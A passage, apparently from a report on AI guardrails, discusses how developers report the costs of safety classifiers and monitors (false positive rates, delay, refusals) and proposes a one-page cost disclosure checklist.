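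A reported cost can still be hard to interpret. One run of CASCADE had a false positive rate of 11.70% counting harmless texts that were either blocked or sent to a person, and 1.51% counting only those that were blocked. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş helpfully published both rates and reported that this setup sent 68.5% of all texts to a person. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for AI agents, counts false positives per task but gives delay as an average per check. If a check takes 0.2 seconds and a task needs 50 of them, users wait an extra 10 seconds per task.

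The leading developers' disclosures are uneven too. Anthropic's 2026 paper on its classifiers reports computing cost, refusals and remaining vulnerabilities, but the company's August announcement about the biology classifier gave no miss rate. OpenAI's work on monitorability omits users' waiting time, while Google DeepMind's paper on probes reports both error rates and running costs. These documents cover different mechanisms, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

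### A short disclosure list

A useful cost report would fit on one page and state:

- Baseline: the exact system without the mechanism, and any safety work it already contains.
- Safety level reached: the harm prevented, measured against the same baseline, and the threshold used.
- Results by domain: separate figures for fields such as biology, security and medicine, and for each main language.
- Units: whether a rate counts requests, sessions, users or tasks, and what counts as a refusal.
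- Sample size and interval: the number of independent cases, where they came from, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference.
- Latency percentiles: the median, 95th and 99th percentiles of extra delay, with the hardware and batch size.
- Denominator: what each percentage is a percentage of, such as the guarded model's computing bill or the previous guardrail's.
- Who bears each cost: the developer, the business customer or the person using the system.
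- Date of the configuration: when the test took place, with the versions of the model, classifier and fallback.
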